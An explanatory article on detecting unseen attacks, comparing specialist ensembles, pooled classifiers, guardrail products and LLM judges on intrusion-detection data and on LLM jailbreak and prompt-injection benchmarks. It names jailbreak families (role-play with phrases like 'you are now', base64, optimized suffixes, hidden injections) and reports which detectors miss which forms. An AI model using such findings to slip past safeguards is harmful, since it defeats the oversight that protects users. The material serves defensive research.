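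A router first picks one specialist to examine each input. This saves computing time and prevents false alarms from adding up across specialists. However, an ordinary router has to choose from a fixed list of classes. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) gives the example of a classifier trained on four classes that assigns examples of a fifth class to one of the four, sometimes with high confidence. A router would likewise send an unseen attack to a specialist that may not be able to detect it, and the other specialists would not score it.

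### An example with ten detectors

Suppose a defender has ten specialists and can accept a total false positive rate of 1%. On benign input, the specialists' scores are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

If each specialist had a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would flag a benign input would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each can flag only about 0.1% of benign inputs, which requires a threshold of 3.09.

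The ten variances add up to 10, so the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of 10, about 3.16. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so the threshold is 2.33 × 3.16, or about 7.36.

A known attack raises its own specialist's score by 3 and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. That specialist's score then exceeds 3.09 about 46% of the time. The sum of all ten scores also rises by 3 on average, but exceeds 7.36 only 8% of the time.

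If an unseen attack raises all ten scores by 0.5, each specialist has about a 0.5% chance of reaching its threshold, so the maximum detects the attack about 5% of the time. The sum rises by 5 on average and detects it 23% of the time.

A router needs a threshold of only 2.33, because a single specialist examines each input. It catches 75% of known attacks if it always sends them to the right specialist, but only 3% of unseen attacks.

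| Rule | Known attack: one score rises by 3 | Unseen attack: all scores rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 46% | 5% |
| Sum | 8% | 23% |
| Router that is always right about known attacks | 75% | 3% |

(Total false positive rate 1%. Chance alarms from the other nine specialists would add about half a percentage point to the 46%.)

The sum does better on the unseen attack because weak signals add up faster than random variation. Ten increases of 0.5 add up to 5, while the standard deviation grows only from 1 to 3.16. On the known attack, adding the scores makes detection worse because nine of the ten contribute only random variation.

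For scores like these, the sum is the best rule against an attack that raises all ten equally. If the attack raises one score by 3 and the defender doesn't know which, the best rule is to add up *e*³ˣ for each score *x*, and the highest score usually contributes most of the total. A meta-classifier trained on ten known attacks of this kind would learn a similar rule, so it would probably also be poor at detecting attacks that raise every score a little.

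A defender who uses the maximum is therefore betting that an unseen attack will closely resemble one known class. This happened with the new user-to-root attacks of 1998, which often ended in the same root shell as the old ones. Using the sum is a bet that the attack will slightly raise the scores of many specialists. A defender can also use both rules, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%. In the example, this would catch at least 39% of the known attacks and 16% of the unseen ones.

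The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The assumption that scores are independent is especially doubtful, because specialists that read the same packets or prompts will often be misled by the same benign inputs. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sum would be 28 instead of 10, and the sum's detection rate for the unseen attack would fall from 23% to 8%. Real scores may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would force the defender to raise the thresholds.

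The increase of 0.5 in every score is also an assumption. An unseen attack may leave all ten scores unchanged. Each rule would then flag the attack 1% of the time, as often as it flags benign input. The attack may even lower some scores, especially if the specialists were trained to ignore other attacks.

Adding specialists makes each known attack harder to catch under the maximum rule, because each specialist must use a higher threshold. At a total false positive rate of 1%, one specialist would catch 75% of the known attacks in the example, ten would catch 46%, and a hundred would catch 24%. The router avoids these higher thresholds, but it does better than the maximum rule only if it sends more than about 62% of known attacks to the right specialist.

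### Choosing the best algorithm for each category

The KDD Cup is an annual data-mining contest. The task in 1999 was to build a classifier that sorted network connections into normal traffic and the four attack categories of the DARPA evaluation, and the contest received 24 entries. The training data contained 24 types of attack, and the test data contained 14 types that were not in the training data.

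In 2003, Maheshkumar Sabhnani and Gursel Serpen tried nine algorithms on the contest data and picked the best one for each category. Their results can be compared with those of the winning entry, which Elkan published in full:

| Category | Test records | Winner, correct category | Winner, any attack category | Best algorithm per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4,166 | 83.3% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
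| Denial of service | 229,853 | 97.1% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| User-to-root | 228 | 13.2% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
| Remote-to-local | 16,189 | 8.4% | 10.3% | 9.6% |

Choosing an algorithm for each category improved on the winner in all four. The largest improvement was for user-to-root attacks, where the detection rate more than doubled, although that was only about 38 more records. Sabhnani and Serpen chose the algorithms by their results on the test data, whereas a defender would have to choose before seeing the attacks, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

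The comparison also mixes up detection and diagnosis, because Elkan counted a record as correct only if the winner put it in the right category. The winner labeled another 30 of the 228 user-to-root records as other kinds of attack, which would also have raised an alarm. Counting these, the winner detected 26.3% of user-to-root attacks, not far below the specialists' 29.8%. Some attacks the specialists missed may also have received another attack label, so their total detection rate could be higher than the table shows. The specialists were clearly better at categorizing these attacks, but it is much less clear that they detected more of them.

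Specialization made little difference to remote-to-local attacks. The winner labeled 14,527 of the 16,189 remote-to-local records as normal, and the best of the nine algorithms raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. These attacks made up 0.23% of the training data and 5.20% of the test data, and many of those in the test data were of new types that a specialist had no examples to learn from. The features also describe the content of a connection only in a few broad counts. Sabhnani and Serpen returned to the problem the following year in *Why machine learning algorithms fail in misuse detection on KDD intrusion detection* (2004).

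The algorithm mattered much more for the attacks that could be recognized at all. One contestant used the nearest-neighbor method, which gives each connection the label of the most similar training example. Its average cost was 0.2523 per record, compared with the winner's 0.2331, and only nine entries did better. But it correctly labeled 95 remote-to-local records, compared with the winner's 1,360. Elkan considered the winner's result on these attacks its main achievement.

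The data have serious flaws. Of the 311,029 test records, only 77,291 are distinct, and denial of service accounts for about three quarters of the total. A detection rate of 97% for that category therefore largely reflects repeated records of a few floods. *KDD Cup 1999*, a dataset guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, reports that attacks in the original DARPA traffic could often be identified by the value of a single packet field, the time-to-live counter. The KDD version corrected some of these problems, but the small differences between algorithms are still weak evidence of how they would compare on a real network.

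### A meta-classifier with unknown training data

Dissanayake and Thayasivam combined their four specialists using a random forest as the meta-classifier. They report an AUROC of 0.9995 on KDDTest+, the standard NSL-KDD test set, and 0.9974 on KDDTest-21, a harder subset of it. The NSL-KDD test data include types of attack that are absent from the training data, so these results look like strong evidence that an ensemble of specialists can detect unseen attacks.

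The meta-classifier made far fewer errors than the individual specialists. According to the published rates, the specialists missed around 1,150 of the 12,833 attacks in KDDTest+, counting only attacks from their own categories, while the meta-classifier missed about 23. The specialists together also raised more than 1,000 false alarms, compared with about 86 for the meta-classifier.

Combining the specialists should bring some improvement, because one may catch what another misses. The meta-classifier also receives their full scores, so it can use a high score that fell just short of a specialist's threshold. But Dissanayake and Thayasivam do not say which records they used to train the random forest. The paper reports test results for the meta-classifier, yet its conclusion calls the meta-classifier's implementation "conceptual" and leaves the design and evaluation to future research.

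If they trained it on some of the test records, it had labeled examples of the supposedly new attacks, which would explain why it had so few misses and false alarms. The result on KDDTest-21 could not rule this out, because every record in that set is also in KDDTest+. The result would be much more impressive if they trained it only on the original training data, but the paper gives no basis for assuming they did.

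The AUROC of 0.9974 is therefore not evidence about unseen attacks. To measure how well the meta-classifier detects them, researchers would have to train it without any test records and report its detection rate separately for attack types absent from the training data. Repeating the experiment on newer data would also help, since Fraunhofer FKIE advises using NSL-KDD "with reservations, if at all".

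### Jailbreak specialists compared with a pooled classifier

MoJE (Mixture of Jailbreak Experts) is an early use of specialists against jailbreaks. It dates from 2024, and its models mostly count how often each word appears in a prompt, so its detection rates are a poor guide to what current detectors can do. But Cornacchia and colleagues also trained a pooled classifier with the same algorithms and data, so we can see what the specialists added.

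MoJE had four specialists, one for each of four collections:

- 512 plain harmful requests
- 1,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password in an online game
- 512 prompts with optimized suffixes
- 666 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites

The benign data were about 59,000 prompts, mostly machine-written instructions. Cornacchia and colleagues set aside a fifth of all the data for testing.

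MoJE takes the highest of the four probabilities if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise takes their average. The average can't be higher than the highest probability, so at a threshold of 0.5, MoJE flags the same prompts as it would if it always took the highest. Averaging only changes how the prompts below the threshold rank against each other.

| Detector | AUROC | Jailbreaks detected | Share of alarms that were genuine |
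|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE | 0.9947 | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| Pooled XGBoost | 0.9946 | 88.0% | 97.1% |
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.9816 | 89.9% | 91.2% |

MoJE caught about 13 more of the roughly 535 jailbreaks in the test set than the pooled XGBoost classifier did, and raised about three more false alarms on nearly 12,000 benign prompts. The two performed almost equally well. A slightly lower threshold for XGBoost might have removed the difference in detection.

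The tie may be partly because the collections are not very distinct classes. Cornacchia and colleagues made the suffix prompts by adding suffixes to the plain harmful requests, so two of the specialists learned from much the same wording. Those two specialists' scores must often rise and fall together, unlike the independent scores in the ten-detector example.

Cornacchia and colleagues also tested MoJE on three collections outside its training data. It caught 7% of the attacks in AART, and none in AttaQ or among the harmful prompts in XSTest, a set of borderline requests. Training a new specialist on each collection raised detection to 94%, 60% and 47%, so the original specialists had mainly lacked examples. Summing the specialists' scores might have caught more of these attacks if several specialists had given them slightly raised scores, but verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't show whether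 they did.

Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to recognize harmful content, caught 84%, 85% and 78% of the same attacks. Cornacchia and colleagues could not check whether its training data included these attacks. Llama Guard also flagged 8.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the original MoJE flagged none.

### Alarms with the wrong name

An unseen attack can set off an alarm because the detector mistakes it for a known one. *Gotta Detect 'Em All* (Mubasshir, Karim and Bertino, 2025) reports this for FBSDetector, a phone app that detects fake base stations. These are radio transmitters that imitate a mobile network's masts so that nearby phones connect to them. The attacker can then track the phones, cut off their service or force them onto older, less secure networks.

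The part of FBSDetector that identifies attacks represents the messages between phone and network as a graph, in which each node is a type of message and arrows show which message followed which. A neural network learns the paths that belong to each attack. Although this is a single model with many possible labels, an ensemble of specialists that reports the highest-scoring one can make the same kind of mistake.

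Mubasshir and colleagues left out one attack at a time and recorded how the model labeled it. These are four of the results:

| Held-out attack | Most common label | Share with that label | Share labeled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMSI catching | Capability hijacking | 58.8% | 0% |
| Energy depletion | RRC replay | 59.4% | 0% |
| Authentication relay | Panic attack | 54.5% | 0% |
| Handover hijacking | Mobile network mapping | 32.4% | 11.4% |

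The model labeled none of the traffic as benign for most of the held-out attacks, and at most 11.4% for any of them. Mubasshir and colleagues conclude that unseen attacks will not go undetected, which is a stronger claim than their results support. All the attacks also used a fake base station, so the held-out attack shared many steps with the known ones. An attack that worked differently might have looked much more like normal traffic.

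The false positive rate also matters, because a model that readily labels unusual traffic as an attack will catch more unseen attacks. The rate was 3.28% when the training data included all the attacks. In a 24-hour test on a phone, the app raised six false alarms. Mubasshir and colleagues consider the app more suitable for people with sensitive information than for the general public.

Correctly identifying an attack helps investigators work out what the attacker wanted and helps defenders choose the right response. IMSI catching, for example, collects the permanent number that identifies a subscriber. When the FBSDetector app recognizes this attack, it can turn off the phone's radio, with the user's permission, before the number leaks. Capability hijacking interferes with the phone's service or forces the phone onto an older network. If the app mistook IMSI catching for capability hijacking,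 it would still warn the user, but it might not turn off the radio in time.

A defender who expects unseen attacks should therefore first use a response that works regardless of the attack's category. FBSDetector lets the user switch to another cell and temporarily block the suspicious one, which helps against any attack that depends on a fake base station. Responses that suit only one attack, or would do harm if the diagnosis were wrong, can wait until there is more evidence for the diagnosis.

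## One classifier trained on all known attacks

What a pooled classifier learns is easiest to see in logistic regression, which gives each feature *x* of an input a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A simple classifier computes a score from weighted features of the input, then converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the known attacks score high and the benign inputs score low. Neural networks also build their own features, but their training has the same aim. In either case, a feature gains influence if it helps separate the two groups, whatever the reason.

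### Shared traits and shortcuts

Suppose the chatbot operator pools the three collections of jailbreaks. Every role-play prompt contains a phrase like "you are now", every encoded prompt contains a long string without spaces, and every optimized suffix ends in odd punctuation. Benign prompts almost never show any of these signs. All the attacks also ask for harmful content, but this is harder to recognize.

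A classifier that checks for the three signs would get nearly every training example right, so training would do little to teach it the shared trait. It would then behave much like an ensemble of three specialist detectors and miss the jailbreak that takes a whole conversation, which has none of the signs.

Researchers call a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, a shortcut. Shortcuts can also come from the way a dataset was put together. Attacks and benign inputs often come from different sources. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, for example, a classifier can learn that anything formatted as an email is harmless. An ordinary test won't reveal this, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples.

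### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much ordinary tests overstate the performance of pooled classifiers. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts.

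The classifiers were probes, which take a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. Fomin mainly used logistic regression on activations from the end of the user's message.

In the ordinary test, Fomin mixed the datasets, divided the prompts into five parts, and tested on each part after training on the other four. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

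| Language model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUROC may exaggerate the difference a little. In the second test, the scores for each dataset come from a different classifier, and these classifiers may not use quite the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

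| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts, about half each | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks, including jailbreaks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

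The Enron emails are all benign, so every error on them is a false alarm. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. A classifier can therefore perform as badly on a new source of legitimate input as on a new attack.

The probe's detection rate on one dataset poorly predicted its rate on another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was held out, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

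Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were removed from training, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. But accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and on injections hidden in outside material from 62.3% to 61.6%. For these two categories, the classifier did almost as well on a new kind of attack as on a new dataset of a familiar kind. The jailbreak result may be too favorable, since some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data.

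### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin trained a second classifier to predict from the activations which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a much larger set of features, ideally with one concept per feature. Only a few are active for any given prompt. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, trained it again with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of its original weight each feature kept in the worst case:

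retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight does not depend on any single dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts and one of 0.7 would give 28.

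Six of the 14 shortcuts were hard to spot because they were active much more often on attacks than on benign prompts, which made them look like good features. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

Removing all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUROC by only about 0.001. Other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

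Fomin also tried to strip the activations of the information that identifies the dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing the same amount of information at random made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on a dataset of injections in emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The signs of a dataset and of an attack therefore seem to overlap. In InjecAgent, for example, the format of a tool's output identifies the dataset, but it is also where the attack is hidden. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

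These experiments give strong evidence that ordinary tests overstate how well a pooled classifier will do on new sources, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the cause.

The size of the problem also depends on how many false alarms the defender accepts. Fomin compared the Llama probe, tested on held-out datasets, with two of Meta's products at the same false positive rates:

| Detector | False positive rate | Jailbreaks detected | Injections in outside material detected |
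|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 55.6% | 60.4% |

The probe did much better than Llama Guard when the limit was 3%. At a limit of 0.4%, it lost more than half its detection rate and was well behind PromptGuard 2. The products may have been trained on some of the same attacks, so the comparison could be unfair to the probe.

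### Whether successful jailbreaks have something in common

A pooled classifier would be more likely to generalize if all jailbreaks worked by the same mechanism and that mechanism left a recognizable sign in the model's activations. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to each of 300 harmful requests, ran the resulting prompts on five language models with three to eight billion parameters, and used an automatic grader to decide whether each answer was harmful. They then trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the attack would succeed.

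When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Half the prompts were successful attacks, so guessing would have been right half the time.

For the held-out test, the researchers left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was usually below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Only a few exceeded 80%. Accuracy was consistently higher on the Mistral model, which had no specific safety training. Neither linear probes nor small neural networks generalized reliably, so the simplicity of a linear probe does not explain the failures.

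These results are evidence against a simple, universal sign of a successful jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues caution that one may still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

The results are limited evidence about attack detection because every prompt in the experiment was an attack. The probes had to separate attacks that worked from those that failed, whereas a detector has to separate attacks from benign prompts. Since all 300 requests were harmful, the probes could not use harmfulness itself to tell success from failure, though a detector could use it to recognize attacks.

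### Guardrail products and general language models

A detector has to understand a request to recognize that it is harmful. General language models may be good at this even without training on attacks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares six of them with five guardrails, which are products that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. The title refers to the idea that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to outperform specialized ones.

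The researchers told each general model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, had 330 benign prompts and 330 plain harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and privacy. It also had more than 4,000 harmful requests in the form of jailbreaks, from three families:

- 3,557 narrative jailbreaks, which use role-play and similar templates
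- 548 syntactic jailbreaks, which change the form of the text, for example with base64 or by reversing it
- 60 generative jailbreaks, which another language model wrote and refined

The overall jailbreak detection rate gives extra weight to the two smaller families. These are the results for four of the general models and all five products:

| System | Type | Plain harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | Benign prompts flagged |
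|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
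| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The order here agrees with its results for individual harm categories.)

LLM Guard caught 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain language, and it missed all the requests in base64. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections rather than plain requests, but missing the plain requests shows that they respond mostly to a prompt's form, not its content. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these products learned surface patterns from the jailbreaks in their training data, as a classifier that relies on shortcuts would.

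The general models were better overall, but Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 caught fewer jailbreaks than Lakera Guard or LLM Guard. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labeling.

Mariaccia and colleagues rank the systems by a score that gives half its weight to the false positive rate and a quarter to each of the two detection rates. A system that never flagged anything would score 0.5 out of 1, and LLM Guard scored 0.70. Even GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% would be too high where attacks are rare, and 330 benign prompts are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

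### Breadth, size and cost

General language models are trained on a much wider range of text than guardrail products, but they are usually also much larger, and BELLS cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. NeMo provides some evidence because it is a detailed prompt for one of OpenAI's general models. In the test, that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the researchers' blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. NeMo caught as many plain harmful requests as GPT-4 but flagged over ten times as many benign prompts. The weaker model probably explains the extra false positives, though the prompts also differed.

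A researcher who replied to the post reported that general models with a few examples in their prompt clearly did better than dedicated guard models of similar size, even after adjusting for false positives. This suggests that breadth matters independently of size.

*BELLS-O*, the 2026 successor to BELLS, gives a more mixed picture. On plain harmful requests, a small dedicated model did as well as a much larger general one:

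| System | Type | Parameters | Harmful requests detected | Benign requests flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Dedicated | 8 billion | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 120 billion | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Ministral 3B | General | 3 billion | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |

The differences in detection are not statistically significant, so a model does not need to be large or have general training to recognize categories of harm that are known in advance.

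The general models had a clearer advantage on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four datasets, and they flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless requests written in jailbreak form, compared with 50.4% for dedicated detectors.

Within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly had fewer false positives but did not detect more jailbreaks. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with 29.3% for Ministral 3B, but it also detected fewer attacks (68.3% compared with 74.4%). The larger model may have been less likely to label any request harmful. The improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is more convincing, because false positives fell from 25.6% to 14.4% while detection rose slightly, from 76.6% to 77.7%. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which detected 88.2% of attacks, compared with 67.3% for the 20-billion-parameter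 version, but had more false positives.

Large commercial models can also cost much more to run. Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 each caught more than 95% of a language model's harmful answers without false positives. GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost $0.95 per thousand prompts, whereas Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds and cost about $0.09, or $0.01 when it processed many prompts together. However, Ministral 3B, also a general model, cost only about $0.01 even when it processed prompts one at a time. It caught 96.1% of harmful answers but flagged 6.9% of harmless ones.

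One reply to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* objected that having a model monitor itself is too expensive for ordinary use because it roughly doubles the computing cost. The researchers answered that a cheaper model could monitor a more expensive one for perhaps 10% extra, but they had not tested this.

*SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), reaches similar conclusions about the trade-off. It describes hand-written rules as fast and easy to interpret but poor at recognizing new jailbreaks. Trained classifiers can capture more complex patterns and generalize better, while language models detect a wide range of attacks but need much more computing power. This comparison is based on how the designs work, so it is weaker evidence than a test on held-out attacks. The survey also warns that any prompt filter may struggle with a new technique that hides harmful content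 in innocent-looking text.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that also draw a harmful answer from the language model. The second share can be much lower, because the model may refuse a request that the guardrail missed. A guardrail's detection rate therefore understates how well the whole system resists attacks.

### Classifying the harm and ignoring the technique

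Jailbreak techniques change, but the attacker still wants the model to produce forbidden content. A defender can therefore train one classifier to recognize that content and ignore how the attacker asks for it.

People disagree about whether also detecting the technique is useful. In the replies to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, one commenter argued that flagging a harmless request in jailbreak form does little damage, since ordinary users don't write such prompts. The researchers replied that some do, for example to write fiction. The commenter also thought detecting techniques could stop unsophisticated attackers but was probably a bad approach against skilled ones, who can find new techniques. That is a good reason to classify harm when unseen techniques are the main concern.

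*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system whose developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A constitution for chemical weapons, for example, lists "acquiring restricted chemicals" as harmful and "explaining high-school chemistry" as harmless. The harmless categories teach the classifier where the boundary lies and reduce unnecessary refusals.

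A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. To make the examples more varied, the developers translate and paraphrase them and rewrite some as known kinds of jailbreak. They also have a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Finally, they fine-tune language models on this data and ordinary harmless text.

One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the probability exceeds a threshold. It learns to do this from training data that pairs every partial answer with the complete answer's label. The input classifier also blocks requests for coded answers that the output classifier could not interpret without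 seeing the request.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some participants did extract harmful information. The prototype also refused far more requests than the later version.

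The second version used smaller classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%.

The system that was tested for thousands of hours was too restrictive for ordinary use, and the one with the low refusal rate had only automated tests. The training data contained many known techniques, and the test attempts may have used some of them, so the 95% does not measure only the detection of unseen techniques.

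An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals per million inputs. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, at most 100 of these refusals would be justified. Investigating each one would be a heavy burden for a security officer, but here the consequence is that some users don't get an answer.

A year later, Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). The team added probes and developed two-stage and "exchange" classifiers. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organization FAR.AI attacked various versions of the system.

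### Harms that are missing from the taxonomy

A classifier that ignores attack techniques still depends on a taxonomy of harms. For example, a constitution that covers only chemical weapons doesn't train the classifier to block requests for malware. The developers can add a category by describing it and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks, but someone has to think of the category first.

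A general language model does not need a written list of harms, but it still applies its own standard of what counts as harmful. In BELLS, GPT-4 flagged 96.7% of malware requests and all the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged only 30% of requests in the "expert advice" category, and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3.3%. Two guardrail products, Lakera Guard and Llama Guard, flagged more of them, at 43.3% and 46.7%. The general models probably interpreted these requests correctly but classified most of them as harmless.

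Prompt injection is a more serious gap, because the inserted instruction may be harmless in itself. An instruction to email someone's search history to a given address is fine if it comes from the user, but an attack if it comes from a product description. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 27.4% of injections hidden in outside material. In *BELLS-O*, no general model caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections, and the dedicated detector PIGuard caught far more. The researchers had told the general models to look for harm, so prompting them to look for injections might have improved their results.

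Fomin tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model. When asked whether a prompt was safe, the model caught 11% of the hidden injections. When the instructions named this kind of attack, it caught 23.5%, and its false positive rate fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. When told to act as a security analyst instead, it caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

### Giving GPT-5 a taxonomy of techniques

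A longer description of known attacks might help a general model in the same way. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) tested this with a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques in seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. The taxonomy draws on earlier research and on 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students tried to jailbreak a language model.

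The detection test used 91 conversations in which the jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 read the user's messages and either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign". It detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Detected both with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
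| Missed both times | 18 |

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the conversations are independent.

But Giarrusso and colleagues did not include any benign conversations, so the false positive rate is unknown. A long list of attack techniques may just have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Fomin's results show that changing the instructions can raise detection with either fewer false alarms or many more, and we can't tell from this test which happened here.

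The taxonomy also helped GPT-5 identify techniques, but only slightly. In a second test, where GPT-5 could also read the chatbot's earlier replies, having the taxonomy raised the share of broad families it found from 22% to 26%, and the share of more specific techniques at the next level from 14% to 20%. GPT-5 was therefore much better at detecting an attack than at identifying the techniques used.

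The researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same collection of conversations, so the test attacks were likely to fit it well. A fair test for unseen classes would leave one family of attacks out of the taxonomy and measure whether GPT-5 still detected them. The remaining descriptions might help it recognize a related technique or lead it to treat anything unlisted as benign.

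## Detectors that learn what normal input looks like

A normality model scores each new input by its distance from a sample of legitimate inputs. It learns from no attacks, so a new attack is no harder to catch than a well-known one if both differ equally from normal input. But legitimate input that the sample did not cover, such as traffic from a new program, can also lie far from the sample.

### Measuring the distance

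Suppose a network administrator records how many connections each office computer makes in an hour and how much data it sends. The averages are 100 connections and 50 megabytes, with standard deviations of 20 connections and 10 megabytes. Computers that make more connections usually send more data, and the correlation between the two features is 0.8.

In one hour, computers A and B each make 140 connections, but A sends 70 megabytes and B sends 30. Both are two standard deviations from the average on each feature, so a rule that checked the features separately would treat them alike, even though only B breaks the usual relationship between connections and data sent.

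The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If *x* is the list of an input's features, *μ* the list of their averages and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, then

*d*(*x*) = √( (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) )

With two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂ standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *r*, this becomes

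*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r*·*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

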